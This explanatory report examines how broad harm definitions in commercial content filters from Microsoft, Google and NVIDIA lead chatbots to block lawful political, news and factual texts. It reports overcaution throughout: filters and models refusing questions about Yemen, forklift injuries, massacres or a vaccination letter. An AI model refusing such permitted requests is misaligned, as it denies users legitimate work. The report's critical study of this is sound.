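# How broad definitions of harm lead content filters to suppress lawful political discussion

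## How a written definition becomes a blocked text

Content moderation means finding and acting on material that breaks the rules of a website, an app or an AI service. Software now does most of the finding. On almost all the major social media platforms, a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, does the first check, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data, according to Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. York and McSherry (2026) trace this shift in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an essay for the digital-rights group EFF. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic cut the human workforce, and platforms began to rely much more on automation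 and continued to do so. AI companies run similar filters on what users type into a chatbot and on its replies.

A content filter works from a list of harm categories, such as violence, hate or self-harm, each with a written definition. It flags a text when it classifies the text as belonging to one of them. The wording of the definitions matters a great deal for political speech, because politics is largely talk about the things these categories name, such as war, guns, drugs, abortion and terrorism. If the definition of violence covers only threats and incitement, the filter won't flag a newspaper's report of a shooting, but it will if the definition includes any description of weapons or injuries.

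### From the definition to a label

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) describe the older way of turning a definition into a filter, which relies on human annotators. Policy staff write a rule and then a longer set of annotation guidelines. Annotators use the guidelines to label a large number of example texts. Engineers then train a classifier on the labelled texts, adjusting its internal weights to fit the patterns in the labels. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", in the words of OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It learns only from the labelled examples, so the annotators' habits become the working definition, whatever the policy staff meant. When the policy staff revise the rule, relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so part of the old rule stays in the training data.

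*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned a written definition of hateful content into a classifier. The definition was fairly careful, excluding neutral statements about a group and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. But the labelling instructions were imprecise, so annotators relied on their own judgment and labelled inconsistently. An early version of the classifier rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team then added 69,000 artificial examples that applied the same insult sometimes to a group of people and sometimes to an object such as a black blanket, so that neither an identity nor an insult would be enough by itself for a hateful rating. The classifier's score on a standard measure of detection quality for hateful content rose from 0.417 to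 0.551 out of a maximum of 1, a real improvement but still far from reliable.

In the newer method, a company skips the annotators and puts the definition itself into a language model's prompt, along with the text to judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning, so a developer can change the rule by editing the policy. But Palla and colleagues and *Case as Judge* (2026) both report that small changes in the prompt's phrasing or layout can change the decision on the same text. Neumann and colleagues add that a moderation rule in a prompt, however firm it looks, ranks below the instructions of the model's own developer.

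How often a model flags posts also depends on how much of the rule it receives. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. When the models received only the short label definitions, 242 words in all, they flagged posts at well above the rate of human annotators. Adding the detailed rules, with their exceptions, roughly halved the flagging. A definition can therefore be too broad because it omits such details.

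A model may not apply even a clear definition correctly. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four language models the same texts under three separate criteria: offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for doing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Meta's Llama 3.1 marked it unsafe under both of those criteria. It also marked a question about which piracy websites to avoid as containing instructions for piracy. Under the wording criterion, all four models erred mostly by flagging too much, often mild, joking or quoted language. The reference labels used to judge the models' answers came from another model, but five human annotators checked 200 examples and mostly agreed with them.

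### From a label to an action

A filter usually returns a number, but its meaning varies between filters. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the manual for a filter that Google sells to other businesses, describes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of 16 categories. The score estimates how likely a text is to belong to the category, not how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher for violence than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes something worse. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its Azure filter instead describes a severity scale with four levels, 0 for safe and 2, 4 and 6 for low, medium and high, and puts journalistic, scientific and medical uses of violent or sexual terms at level 0.

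Somebody then has to set a threshold, the score or level at which the system blocks a flagged text. Lowering the threshold lets less harmful writing through but blocks more harmless writing. Microsoft suggests a lower threshold for children's games than for adult ones. Outsiders often can't see what the threshold is. Chance and Chang (2026) point out in *Policy Over Purpose* that OpenAI publishes the categories of its moderation service but not the cut-off that turns a score into a decision.

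Blocking is only one possible response to a flag. A platform can also demote a post, moving it lower in people's feeds, or suspend the account behind it. A chat model can refuse all or part of a request. Or a flag can lead to a second check. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers that pick out anything in the general area, then has a slower reasoning model check that material against a detailed list. A broad category does little damage in the first step because the second step checks what it flags.

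A broad definition of harm does more damage when flagged text is blocked automatically, and the vendor that wrote a commercial filter's definition rarely decides whether that happens. Google Cloud leaves the thresholds to its customers and disclaims responsibility for how they use the scores. A lawful post can therefore be blocked without anyone at either company having decided that posts like it should be.

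### Mistaken flags and overbroad rules

Over-moderation, the blocking or restricting of legitimate speech, can come from a classification error or from an overbroad definition. The flag on "black women." was a classification error, because OpenAI's definition of hateful content did not cover the phrase. Google's "Politics" category has an overbroad definition. It includes political news and "discussions of social, governmental, and public policy", so a leaflet about rent control belongs there. If the filter gives the leaflet a confidence score of 0.99, it is working correctly, but a customer who blocks everything above 0.8 will block lawful advocacy even though no error has occurred at any step.

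Flagging the same text can be an error under one definition and arguably correct under another. Chance and Chang studied slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed and use among themselves. Meta's definition of hate for Llama Guard 3 covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for their personal characteristics, so flagging a friendly in-group use would be an error. Google's hate-speech policy for ShieldGemma explicitly names racial slurs, though it permits positive references to a group. Flagging the same friendly message is arguably correct under Google's definition, and any fault lies with whoever wrote the policy.

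Definitions most often become too broad by naming a subject when they were meant to cover an act. Threatening someone with a gun is an act, but Google's "Firearms & Weapons" category covers content that "mentions knives, guns, personal weapons", and Microsoft's violence category includes language that "describes weapons". Similarly, a rule against anything about a banned organisation will catch its recruiters, but also reporters and historians who write about it and citizens who think the ban is a mistake, since they all have to name it. Other definitions put lawful and unlawful things under one label. Google's "Illicit Drugs" category covers recreational drugs and paraphernalia, but also medicinal use of drugs such as marijuana. A patient's account of a prescription and a dealer's advertisement therefore get the same flag, and a Google customer who relies on that flag alone can't block the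 advertisement without also blocking the patient's account.

### Why most flags can be wrong, and why accuracy is not the cure

Classification errors are more common than a filter's headline accuracy suggests, because harmful posts are rare. Take 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which sounds respectable. It makes 900 correct flags. But 2% of the 99,000 harmless posts is 1,980, so of 2,880 flags in total about 69% are wrong. In general, the share of flags that are right, which statisticians call precision, is

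precision = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

where p is the share of posts that are harmful, c the share of harmful posts the filter catches, and w the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. Here that gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 0.31. The rarer the harm, the worse it gets. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. At that rate the same filter would make 36 correct flags per 100,000 prompts and about 2,000 wrong ones.

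Real filters can perform much like the invented one. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, human annotators judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts to be harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with the full policy in its prompt, had a precision of 0.31 on those posts, meaning about 69% of its flags were wrong. Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55. These figures are rough because the sample contained only about 27 harmful posts. Every flag from Bluesky's own moderation service was correct, but the service caught only 12% of the posts the annotators considered harmful.

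Engineers can work on numbers like these by collecting better examples, retraining the filter or raising its threshold. None of this fixes an overbroad definition, and some of it leads the filter to flag more lawful posts. Suppose a category covers any post that mentions a firearm, that 3,000 of the 100,000 posts do so, and that 100 of those threaten or plan violence. A perfect filter flags exactly those 3,000 posts. Every flag is correct under the definition, yet 2,900 of them, about 97%, fall on hunters, collectors, reporters and people arguing about gun laws. A poor filter that found only half of the gun posts would flag about 1,450 lawful ones, half as many as the perfect filter.

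The usual evaluation won't reveal the problem, because engineers measure accuracy against labels that annotators made by following the same definition. Raising the confidence threshold won't fix it either, because an editorial that discusses rifles in every paragraph is more clearly "about firearms" than a veiled threat is. A severity scale can help if it places journalism and debate at the safe end. Zhang and colleagues separate the question of whether a model applies a criterion from the question of whether anyone should apply it.

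In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues also collected 1,000 posts from verified news outlets, universities, governments and similar bodies, and their annotators found nothing harmful in them. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of these posts using its built-in categories and 4.5% with Bluesky's policy in its prompt. Changing only the definition removed about 70% of the flags. It is hard to know how many of the original flags were errors, because the study scored them against Bluesky's rules and some may have been correct under Llama Guard's own.

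### Subjects and viewpoints

An overbroad definition can still treat all sides alike. A category that covers every post about guns is a subject restriction, because it limits speech on the topic whatever position the speaker takes. Blocking posts that support gun rights while allowing comparable posts that support gun control is viewpoint discrimination.

American courts have worked out this distinction in the most detail, recently in the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while expressly allowing them to offer acceptance and support or to assist a gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. The Court held that laws restricting speech by subject are presumptively unconstitutional, that viewpoint discrimination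 is a more "egregious form" of such restriction, and that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)* records a vote of eight to one. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states may regulate the practice of medicine.

Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority in a concurrence excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kagan's Arguments* (2026). She argued that the opposite law, one that banned therapy affirming a young person's identity and permitted therapy to change it, would raise the same constitutional problem. She wrote that a law that barred counsellors from discussing the subject at all would raise a harder question. But she had warned in an earlier case that even a rule neutral on its face may "give one side of a debatable public question an advantage".

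That warning also applies to filters. A campaign against a gun law may have to discuss rifles and magazines, while a campaign for it can talk about school safety. A filter that targets mentions of weapons could therefore block more of the first campaign's texts, even if the filter's wording is politically neutral. A paired test could measure whether this happens in practice by submitting two texts that differ only in political position and comparing the outcomes.

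### Who has to follow which standard

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits governments, so it applies when a public body, such as a state school, filters content. It does not stop a private company from deleting lawful posts or favouring one side, so calling a company's filter viewpoint-discriminatory does not mean that it breaks the Constitution. Legal definitions of restrictable speech are still a useful comparison for companies' definitions of harm. *Chiles* lists only a few kinds of speech, among them fraud, defamation and "fighting words", that governments may restrict by content without automatically facing the strictest review. The Court describes these categories as narrowly drawn, a description that few commercial harm categories would fit.

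Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, lets states restrict expression only through clear laws and only where necessary for listed aims, such as protecting the rights of others or public order. The UN committee that interprets the treaty adds that restrictions must be proportionate. The treaty binds states, but under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding, companies should respect the same rights.

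Civil-society groups have tried to turn these general duties into working rules for moderation. The Santa Clara Principles, which EFF urges companies to adopt, call on them to build human rights into every stage of moderation, and to remove content or suspend accounts automatically only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the system. The accuracy requirement addresses classification errors, so a filter that applied an overbroad definition flawlessly would meet it. The resulting restrictions would still have to be necessary under Article 19.

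## Microsoft's violence category: guns, shootings and the news

Microsoft sells access to AI models through Azure, its cloud-computing business, and runs a content filter on nearly all of them. A firm that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model through Azure also gets the filter. The filter grades text in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft publishes a definition and a detailed severity table for each, so outsiders can work out what the wording covers, though not how the classifier applies it.

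### What the definition covers

Microsoft currently defines violence as language about "physical actions intended to hurt, injure, damage, or kill someone or something". The definition also includes language that "describes weapons, guns, and related entities", so it covers a sentence about a shotgun in a museum case even though the sentence describes no violent act. The listed examples are weapons, bullying and intimidation, terrorism and violent extremism, and stalking.

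Microsoft doesn't explain "related entities" in the definition, nor did it in an older manual from 2024, *Content filtering*, which used the same phrase. It is more explicit about a related product, a set of language models that developers use to test an AI system's replies for harmful content. There, it defines violence to include descriptions of weapons "and related entities, such as manufacturers and associations". If the filter uses the phrase in the same sense, a text describing the National Rifle Association, America's best-known gun-rights group, belongs in a harm category. But the products are separate, and the phrase may have a different meaning in the filter.

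### What the severity table adds

For each of the four severity levels, Microsoft's table gives a description and a sample text.

The safe level includes terms related to violence in contexts such as education, media, official statistics, history, medicine and science. It also includes "hunting or shooting sport and guns technical specifications", so a lot of ordinary talk about guns is rated safe even though the definition covers it.

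Microsoft's low severity level covers violent scenes in fiction, personal experiences of violence, and "biased, prejudiced, judgmental, or opinionated views on violence". Its sample text for this level defends the physical punishment of children, which some countries ban and others allow. A lawful opinion on a disputed question therefore gets a higher severity score than a neutral statement on the same subject.

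The medium level covers threats, violent fantasies, bullying and instructions for violence. The sample text advises the reader to go to another city and shoot a stranger with a silenced gun. But the level also includes plain references to known mass shootings, to genocide and the Holocaust as history, and to terrorist and extremist groups and events. Microsoft adds the words "without endorsement or glorification" to each of these entries, so it meant to include neutral mentions, and the wording also covers statements that condemn the killings. When the filter rates a memorial speech for the victims of a school shooting as medium, it is correctly following a definition that is too broad.

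The high level mostly covers terrorist propaganda, recruitment and plans for attacks, with a bomb threat against a hospital as the sample. It also includes information about the leaders and members of terrorist groups, which newspapers routinely publish, and any content that "references forced labor including children, domestic servitude, stalking, and forced medical procedures". By that wording, a charity's appeal against child labour in mines belongs at the same level as the bomb threat.

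Microsoft also publishes a finer scale from 0 to 7, which it combines in pairs to produce the four levels, so 6 and 7 become high. Level 6 covers descriptions of extremist and terrorist groups, "mass killings and explicit physical damage in high gore". The phrase "in high gore" could apply only to the physical damage, in which case a sober description of a mass killing is high on this scale but medium in the four-level table. It could also apply to the whole list, in which case the scale and the table mostly agree. The sample text for level 6 calls for killing a whole group of people, which suggests that Microsoft had something much worse than a news report in mind.

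### What the filter blocks, and who can change it

By default, Microsoft's filter blocks text rated medium or high for violence, in both users' prompts and the model's replies, and allows text rated safe or low. Taken literally, this setting blocks every reference to a known mass shooting.

When the filter blocks a prompt, the model doesn't answer it, and the customer's app receives an error that names the category. When the filter blocks a reply, an app that waits for the complete answer usually gets nothing. If the app shows the answer as the model writes it, the text stops where the filter cuts it off, so a student who asks about the Srebrenica massacre might see half an explanation.

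All customers can move the threshold to low or high, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. They need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off or have it label text without blocking anything. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and Microsoft is not accepting new ones. Customers can't delete the violence check on prompts and replies. They can replace its settings, but only if they have an owner's role on the customer's account. The student who got half an explanation doesn't have that role, and the teacher probably doesn't either.

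Microsoft sets a stricter default threshold, low, for image models that customers rent through one part of its model catalogue. The low level for images includes guns and other weapons "in display and in use", so the filter could block a picture of a rifle on a shop wall, whether it is for an advertisement or a poster against gun sales.

### Which setting is the strict one?

A customer who wants to change the threshold will find contradictory descriptions in Microsoft's manuals. The page with the severity table describes the "Low" setting as flagging content "at low severity and higher" but calls it the "least restrictive setting". It describes "High" as flagging only the most severe content but calls it the "most restrictive". These labels are reversed, because a filter that flags low, medium and high severity text flags the most. *Configure content filters* correctly calls that combination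 the strictest.

Two posts on Microsoft's support forum suggest how the mix-up arose. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, described four hours with support staff who advised setting the filter to high so that it would let more through. When he tried this, the filter blocked more, and it blocked less once he set it back to low. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026), the user describes his setting as "Lowest blocking", meaning that the filter blocks only high-severity text. Settings in the control panel seem to be named for how much the filter blocks, and those in the manual for how severe a text must be before the filter acts, so "Low" in one is "High" in the other. The manual's "least restrictive" label fits the control panel, but its description of what the setting does fits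 the severity scale.

That explanation is based on two users' accounts, but the practical risk is clear. A newspaper that wants its AI tool to handle crime stories might pick "Low" because the manual calls it least restrictive. If the setting works as the manual describes, the filter would then block opinions about violence as well as references to massacres. Microsoft also advises customers to "start restrictive" by choosing higher severity thresholds, which would be the least restrictive place to start on the severity scale. In its toolkit for Windows, Microsoft avoids the confusion by naming the setting after the maximum severity it allows.

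### Four texts about guns

Four short invented texts show how the published wording would treat a debate about a gun bill. They refer to a real school shooting, in which a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012.

| Text | Entries that fit | Level | Result at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-rights group: "This bill bans a rifle that millions of Americans own. Tell your senator to vote no." | No exact match; nearest are gun specifications and opinionated views on violence | Safe or low | Passes |
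| Gun-control group: "A gunman killed twenty children at Sandy Hook with a rifle like this. Tell your senator to vote yes." | References to known mass shootings | Medium | Blocked |
| News report: "A gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School on Friday." | Media; references to known mass shootings | Safe or medium | Unclear |
| Hunting guide: "For deer, use a .308 rifle and aim just behind the shoulder." | Hunting; instructions for violence against an animal | Safe, probably | Passes |

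Neither the definition nor the table mentions a position on gun control. The two campaign statements are about the same bill, both are lawful, and neither encourages violence. Yet on this reading, the filter blocks the second statement because it cites a massacre in support of the bill, and passes the first because opponents can argue against the bill without mentioning one.

The definition alone would suggest the opposite, that the category burdens opponents of a gun law more, because it names guns and their campaign has to discuss them. The severity table reverses this by rating most discussion of guns as safe and massacres as medium. Telling which side a broad category burdens therefore requires knowing the severity levels and the threshold as well as the definition. At the strictest setting, the first statement might also be filtered if the classifier treats it as an opinionated view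 on violence.

The burden does not always fall on the same side. A gun-rights group that wants armed guards in schools may also cite Sandy Hook, and Microsoft would then rate its statement medium too. A gun-control group can rely on official statistics about shootings, which Microsoft rates safe. Arguments that cite massacres get the higher rating, and gun-control advocates probably make them more often. Disputes over genocide are similar. A campaign for recognition of the Armenian genocide has to refer to it, which Microsoft rates medium under violence. The opposing side may fare no better, since Microsoft's hate table also puts denial of well-documented atrocities at medium.

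The news report and the hunting guide each match two conflicting entries. Microsoft lists "media" as a safe context but rates references to mass shootings as medium, and it gives no rule for which entry takes precedence. Two sensible annotators might well rate the news report differently. Historians have the same difficulty, since history is a safe context but "historical references to genocide" are medium. The safe level names hunting, but the medium level includes instructions for a violent act "against an animal". A sensible annotator would rate the hunting guide safe, because the mention of hunting is more specific.

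This analysis is based on the definitions, not on tests of the filter. The classifier is a trained model that reflects its annotators' habits, and it may pass the Sandy Hook statement every time or block the hunting guide. Finding out would require running many pairs of statements through the filter at a fixed threshold.

### A request for news about Yemen

In January 2026, Lee (2026), a developer at LG Electronics, complained on Microsoft's support forum in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* that the filter's ratings had changed although his company had not touched its settings. He gave two examples, both in Korean. One asked the chatbot to check the internet for news about the situation in Yemen, where there has been a long civil war, and the other asked whether there was any recent IT news. He wrote that the filter had previously blocked both as high-severity violence but now rated them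 low and let them through.

Neither request is close to high severity under Microsoft's table. A request for news about a war contains no propaganda or plan of attack, and a request for IT news has nothing to do with violence. The original blocks look like classification errors. Language may be part of the reason, because Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages, not including Korean, and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

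Lee worried that the filter had become too lenient. He asked whether the new ratings were an improvement or might let harmful content through, and he wanted consistent behaviour that his team could plan around. A week later, a forum moderator working for Microsoft posted a summary of the support case. It described the problem as "sensitive prompts" getting through and the remedy as filter settings that blocked such prompts "as per design", and it recorded that the customer was satisfied. It did not explain why the ratings had changed, or why a question about the news had ever counted as violent. If the recommended settings did block the Yemen request again, support staff had restored the original error as intended behaviour, but the summary is too brief to be sure of that.

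JDA (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, made another complaint on behalf of a firm of forensic engineers, who investigate the causes of accidents. The firm's chatbot searched its case files, and the filter cut off answers about forklift accidents because the files described injuries. A Microsoft moderator called this "expected behavior" and wrote that the filter reacts to factual descriptions of injury "regardless of intent or tone". She suggested summarising the records in more abstract language before giving them to the chatbot. That advice would be awkward for a reporter or workplace safety campaigner, whose case may depend on describing the injury.

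The firm had set the filter to "LOW", an ambiguous label. If "LOW" meant low severity and above, the engineers had picked the strictest setting by mistake and could have fixed much of the problem themselves. If it meant the least blocking, the filter had rated forklift accidents as high-severity violence. The moderator didn't ask which meaning applied.

These anecdotes come from people who wrote to a support forum because something had gone wrong, so they don't measure how often the filter blocks news or factual records. Some may not involve the filter. Mujtaba blamed it for a chatbot that declined to book medical appointments, but the message he quoted, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", reads like a refusal by the model, and another user on the forum pointed out that the model can refuse independently of the filter.

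### Why customers want a wide category

Some customers welcome a filter that blocks too much. In Microsoft's promotional article *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, South Australia's education department describes a trial of a chatbot called EdChat with nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers in eight secondary schools. Simon Chapman, the department's director of digital architecture, called the filter "a must-have" and said the department could not have moved as fast without it. The article gives no figures on what the filter blocked, rightly or wrongly. Schools may prefer overblocking because letting through one set of instructions for an attack would cause a scandal, while blocking twenty questions about the Holocaust might only lead to a teacher's complaint.

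Law enforcement has also applied pressure. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies on December 3, 2026. The letters followed a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas that had been linked to AI chats. The prosecutors asked for stronger safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence. A narrow definition of harm could cover such planning, but people who plan an attack rarely say so, and some study earlier shootings first, so their questions can look the same as a student's. That is probably the best reason for putting mentions of mass shootings at a level that the filter blocks.

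Microsoft answers the complaint that one definition can't suit everyone by saying that customers can adjust it. Sarah Bird, who leads its responsible AI work, says a gaming platform will likely set different standards for violent language than a classroom would. Adjustment helps with opinions about violence, which pass at the default setting but which a school can choose to block. It helps much less with references to massacres, because the filter rates both the advice to shoot a stranger and the plain reference to Sandy Hook as medium, so any threshold that blocks the first also blocks the second. A newspaper or campaign group that raises its threshold to allow the reference must also allow the murder advice or build a second filter to catch it.

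Human reviewers could distinguish threats from lawful discussion of violence. In an e-book introducing the product to firms that moderate users' posts, Microsoft suggests automatically blocking only high-risk content, approving low-risk content, and sending all medium-risk content to a human moderator. A moderator would see at once that a vigil announcement is not a threat. A social network could hold the announcement for an hour until a moderator decided, but a chatbot's user expects a reply within seconds, and the filter's default setting blocks medium-risk text without human review.

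## Google's and NVIDIA's lists: politics and health beside violence

Microsoft's four categories all name harms, however broadly the company defines them. Google Cloud's text moderation service scores text on 16 attributes, most of which are subjects rather than harms. Google Cloud says these "safety attributes" include "harmful categories" and topics that may be considered sensitive, but it doesn't mark which are which, and the service returns all 16 in one list of names and scores.

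Judging by their definitions, six attributes describe content that many websites would want to limit: toxic, derogatory, violent, and sexual content, insults, and profanity. Four more cover grim or dangerous subjects: death and tragedy, weapons, illicit drugs, and war. The other six are politics, health, religion, law, finance, and public safety, which together cover much of what a newspaper prints.

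Google defines the subjects broadly. Health covers vaccination, medication and support groups. War includes any discussion of military services, even if unrelated to a war, so a petition for better army housing probably belongs there. The legal attribute covers "primary legal materials", which would include the text of the First Amendment. Public safety covers relief organisations, such as a flood charity.

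Such labels have good uses that don't require treating a subject as harmful. An airline may want to keep its advertisements away from stories about plane crashes, and a newspaper could sort its readers' letters by topic.

Google Cloud's confidence score suits this kind of sorting because it estimates only whether a text belongs to a category. But when Google compares its two sentences about a violent robot, it describes the same score as a probability "of being unsafe". That description makes some sense for violence but none for politics. Customers can request a newer version of the model that also returns severity scores, but only for some categories, according to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for programmers. The default version returns only confidence scores.

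### How a topic becomes a refusal

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from the chip maker NVIDIA, is one program that blocks text based on these scores. Developers use it to check users' messages to a chatbot and the model's replies. It can send each user's message to Google's service before the message reaches the model.

NVIDIA's manual page for this feature, *GCP Text Moderation Integration*, describes two settings. The simple one refuses a message if any score that Google returns is above 0.80. The detailed one lets the developer write a separate rule for each category. NVIDIA's sample configuration uses only the simple setting.

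The manual doesn't exempt politics, health or any other attribute from the simple setting. The library's code also suggests that none is exempt. Part of its function for calling Google's service appears in *OpenAI Moderations API*, a draft change to NeMo Guardrails. Those lines record scores by category name and return them with a single maximum. They don't prove that the maximum covers all 16 attributes, but it would be odd to exempt some without telling developers. The code also labels the maximum a "risk score" and the list of categories "violations", so it treats Google's estimate that a text is about health as a measure of how risky the text is.

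Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to polish a letter to her state senator about a school vaccination bill. The letter is polite, and Google's service scores it 0.03 for toxic, 0.88 for health and 0.93 for politics. If the maximum score covers all 16 attributes, it is 0.93, so NeMo Guardrails blocks the letter and the chatbot replies that it cannot answer. An abusive message to the same senator that scores 0.75 for toxic, and lower for everything else, gets through.

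Her letter fails whether she supports the bill or opposes it, because either version is about health and politics. The rule therefore restricts messages by subject. Raising the threshold doesn't help much. The letter still fails at 0.90, and although it passes at 0.95, so does any message that scores 0.94 for toxic. The detailed setting solves the problem, because NVIDIA's example of it checks only the toxic score, and the letter's 0.03 is far below the limit.

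Taking the highest score is a reasonable rule when every category is a harm. The draft code for OpenAI's moderation service also blocks a text if any category scores above 0.8. But OpenAI's 13 categories cover harms such as harassment, hate and advice on committing crimes, so a letter about vaccination fits none of them.

Like NVIDIA, LiteLLM applies one number to Google's mixed list. This tool, which passes requests to many companies' models, gives each category the same default threshold unless the developer has set one for that category.

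### NVIDIA's own categories

NVIDIA also makes safety models, which are language models trained to judge conversations. The standard prompt for its *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety* lists 23 "unsafe content categories" by name only, including "Guns and Illegal Weapons", "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy", "Immoral/Unethical" and "Needs Caution".

Unlike Google's service, this model first rates a message as safe or unsafe, and names a category only if the message is unsafe. A political letter can therefore pass. But the prompt doesn't define what makes political text unsafe. "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" could mean false claims about politics, or it could mean politics, false claims and conspiracy theories. A leaflet for rent control would be unsafe only on the second reading.

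The category's history leaves the question open. *Aegis* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA built the first version of the dataset behind its safety models. Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labelled about 26,000 prompts and conversations, and at least three judged each one. Their written guidelines covered 12 core categories, including violence, hate and guns but not politics. If a text seemed toxic but fitted none of these categories, the annotator chose "Other" and wrote in a category of their own.

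The researchers later sorted these write-in answers into nine extra categories. In 2024 they called one of them "Political campaigning/Misinformation", which groups an ordinary democratic activity with falsehood. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". Because the category was built from texts that annotators had found toxic, it probably contains few calm policy arguments. The 2025 paper also describes the nine categories as sparse, so the model had few examples from which to learn what "political" meant.

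### What the annotators were told

Annotators had to judge the whole context rather than single words and choose as few categories as possible, which was sensible. But they also had to watch for cues such as "does the text make you feel uncomfortable", which is a poor guide for political speech. A description of a late abortion or a bombed hospital is likely to make readers uncomfortable even if the writer has done nothing wrong.

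Agreement between annotators was about 74%, even with guidelines, audits and regular group training. If that figure is the share of labels that matched, they differed on roughly one label in four.

Annotators who were unsure could choose "Needs Caution". Under the written policy, this category covers text that is toxic, unethical or immoral in general, or that "goes against social norms". Many political campaigns go against social norms because they aim to change them. An argument for legalising all drugs would fit this description in most countries.

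In the 2025 dataset, most annotators chose "Needs Caution" for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled examples, or 13%. The share of examples counted as unsafe rises from 52% to 65% if a developer treats these doubtful texts as unsafe rather than safe.

In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of a model, a permissive one that treated doubtful texts as safe and a defensive one that treated them as harmful. They tested both on prompts that OpenAI had labelled. The permissive version scored 0.77 and the defensive version 0.68 on F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught and has a maximum of 1. The two were almost equal at ranking texts from harmless to harmful, which doesn't depend on where a model draws the line between them. The defensive version seems to have drawn that line in a worse place, at least by OpenAI's labels.

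In the 2025 experiments, Ghosh and colleagues treated doubtful texts as safe, but NVIDIA's standard prompt lists "Needs Caution" among the unsafe categories. A developer who reads only the prompt could easily think the model is meant to flag doubtful texts.

### Definitions that list what is allowed

The researchers also wrote a fuller policy, in a format they took from Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety models. Under each category, it lists what a text or chatbot "should not" do and what it "can" do. In the guns category, a text or chatbot should not encourage firearm crimes or help people commit them, but it can "discuss firearms and the arguments for and against firearm ownership".

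That line removes most of the problem with a category named "Guns and Illegal Weapons". Although the category is named after a subject, its definition covers an act and expressly protects debate on the subject. The violence category also permits discussion of historical events involving violence. This policy would allow both campaign statements in the invented gun debate, including the one about Sandy Hook that Microsoft's table puts at medium severity.

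The health categories differ in the same way. To test whether their 2025 model could apply new categories, the researchers wrote one called "Medical Advice", which forbids personal diagnoses and false claims about treatments but allows general information about conditions and medicines. The letter to the senator contains no diagnosis, so it would pass unless it made false claims about vaccines. Google's health attribute covers the letter whether or not its claims are true.

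The format doesn't guarantee a good definition, though. The hate category permits discussion of discrimination but says a text should not "discuss prejudice" towards a protected group, and it is hard to discuss discrimination without discussing prejudice. The privacy category covers text that mentions a name or address, which, read strictly, would include any letter that names a senator. Only a later line limits the category to details that aren't public.

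NVIDIA had a practical reason to list hazards by name alone. Ghosh and colleagues compared models trained on full descriptions of the hazards with models trained on only the names. Every version had an average F1 score between 0.79 and 0.81 across four tests. The descriptions gave no consistent advantage and made training about five times slower. The researchers suspect that the underlying model already contains enough general knowledge to identify a hazard from its name.

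This is decent evidence that category names are enough for detecting harmful requests, but none of the four tests was designed around political debate. All the models learned from annotators who used guidelines. The gun guidelines cover only help or encouragement for specific crimes, so a model could have learned not to flag gun debates even if its prompt lists the category only as "Guns". It couldn't learn a similar limit for the political category because nobody had written one.

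NVIDIA uses the longer format elsewhere, in *categories.py* (2025), a file of guardrail code. The file gives 11 categories with "should not" lists, nearly all of them with permissions too, and leaves out politics. But the shorter wording returns when the filter acts. A user whose prompt violates the gun rule gets a message that cites "the presence of weapons content", which names the subject rather than how the prompt broke the rule.

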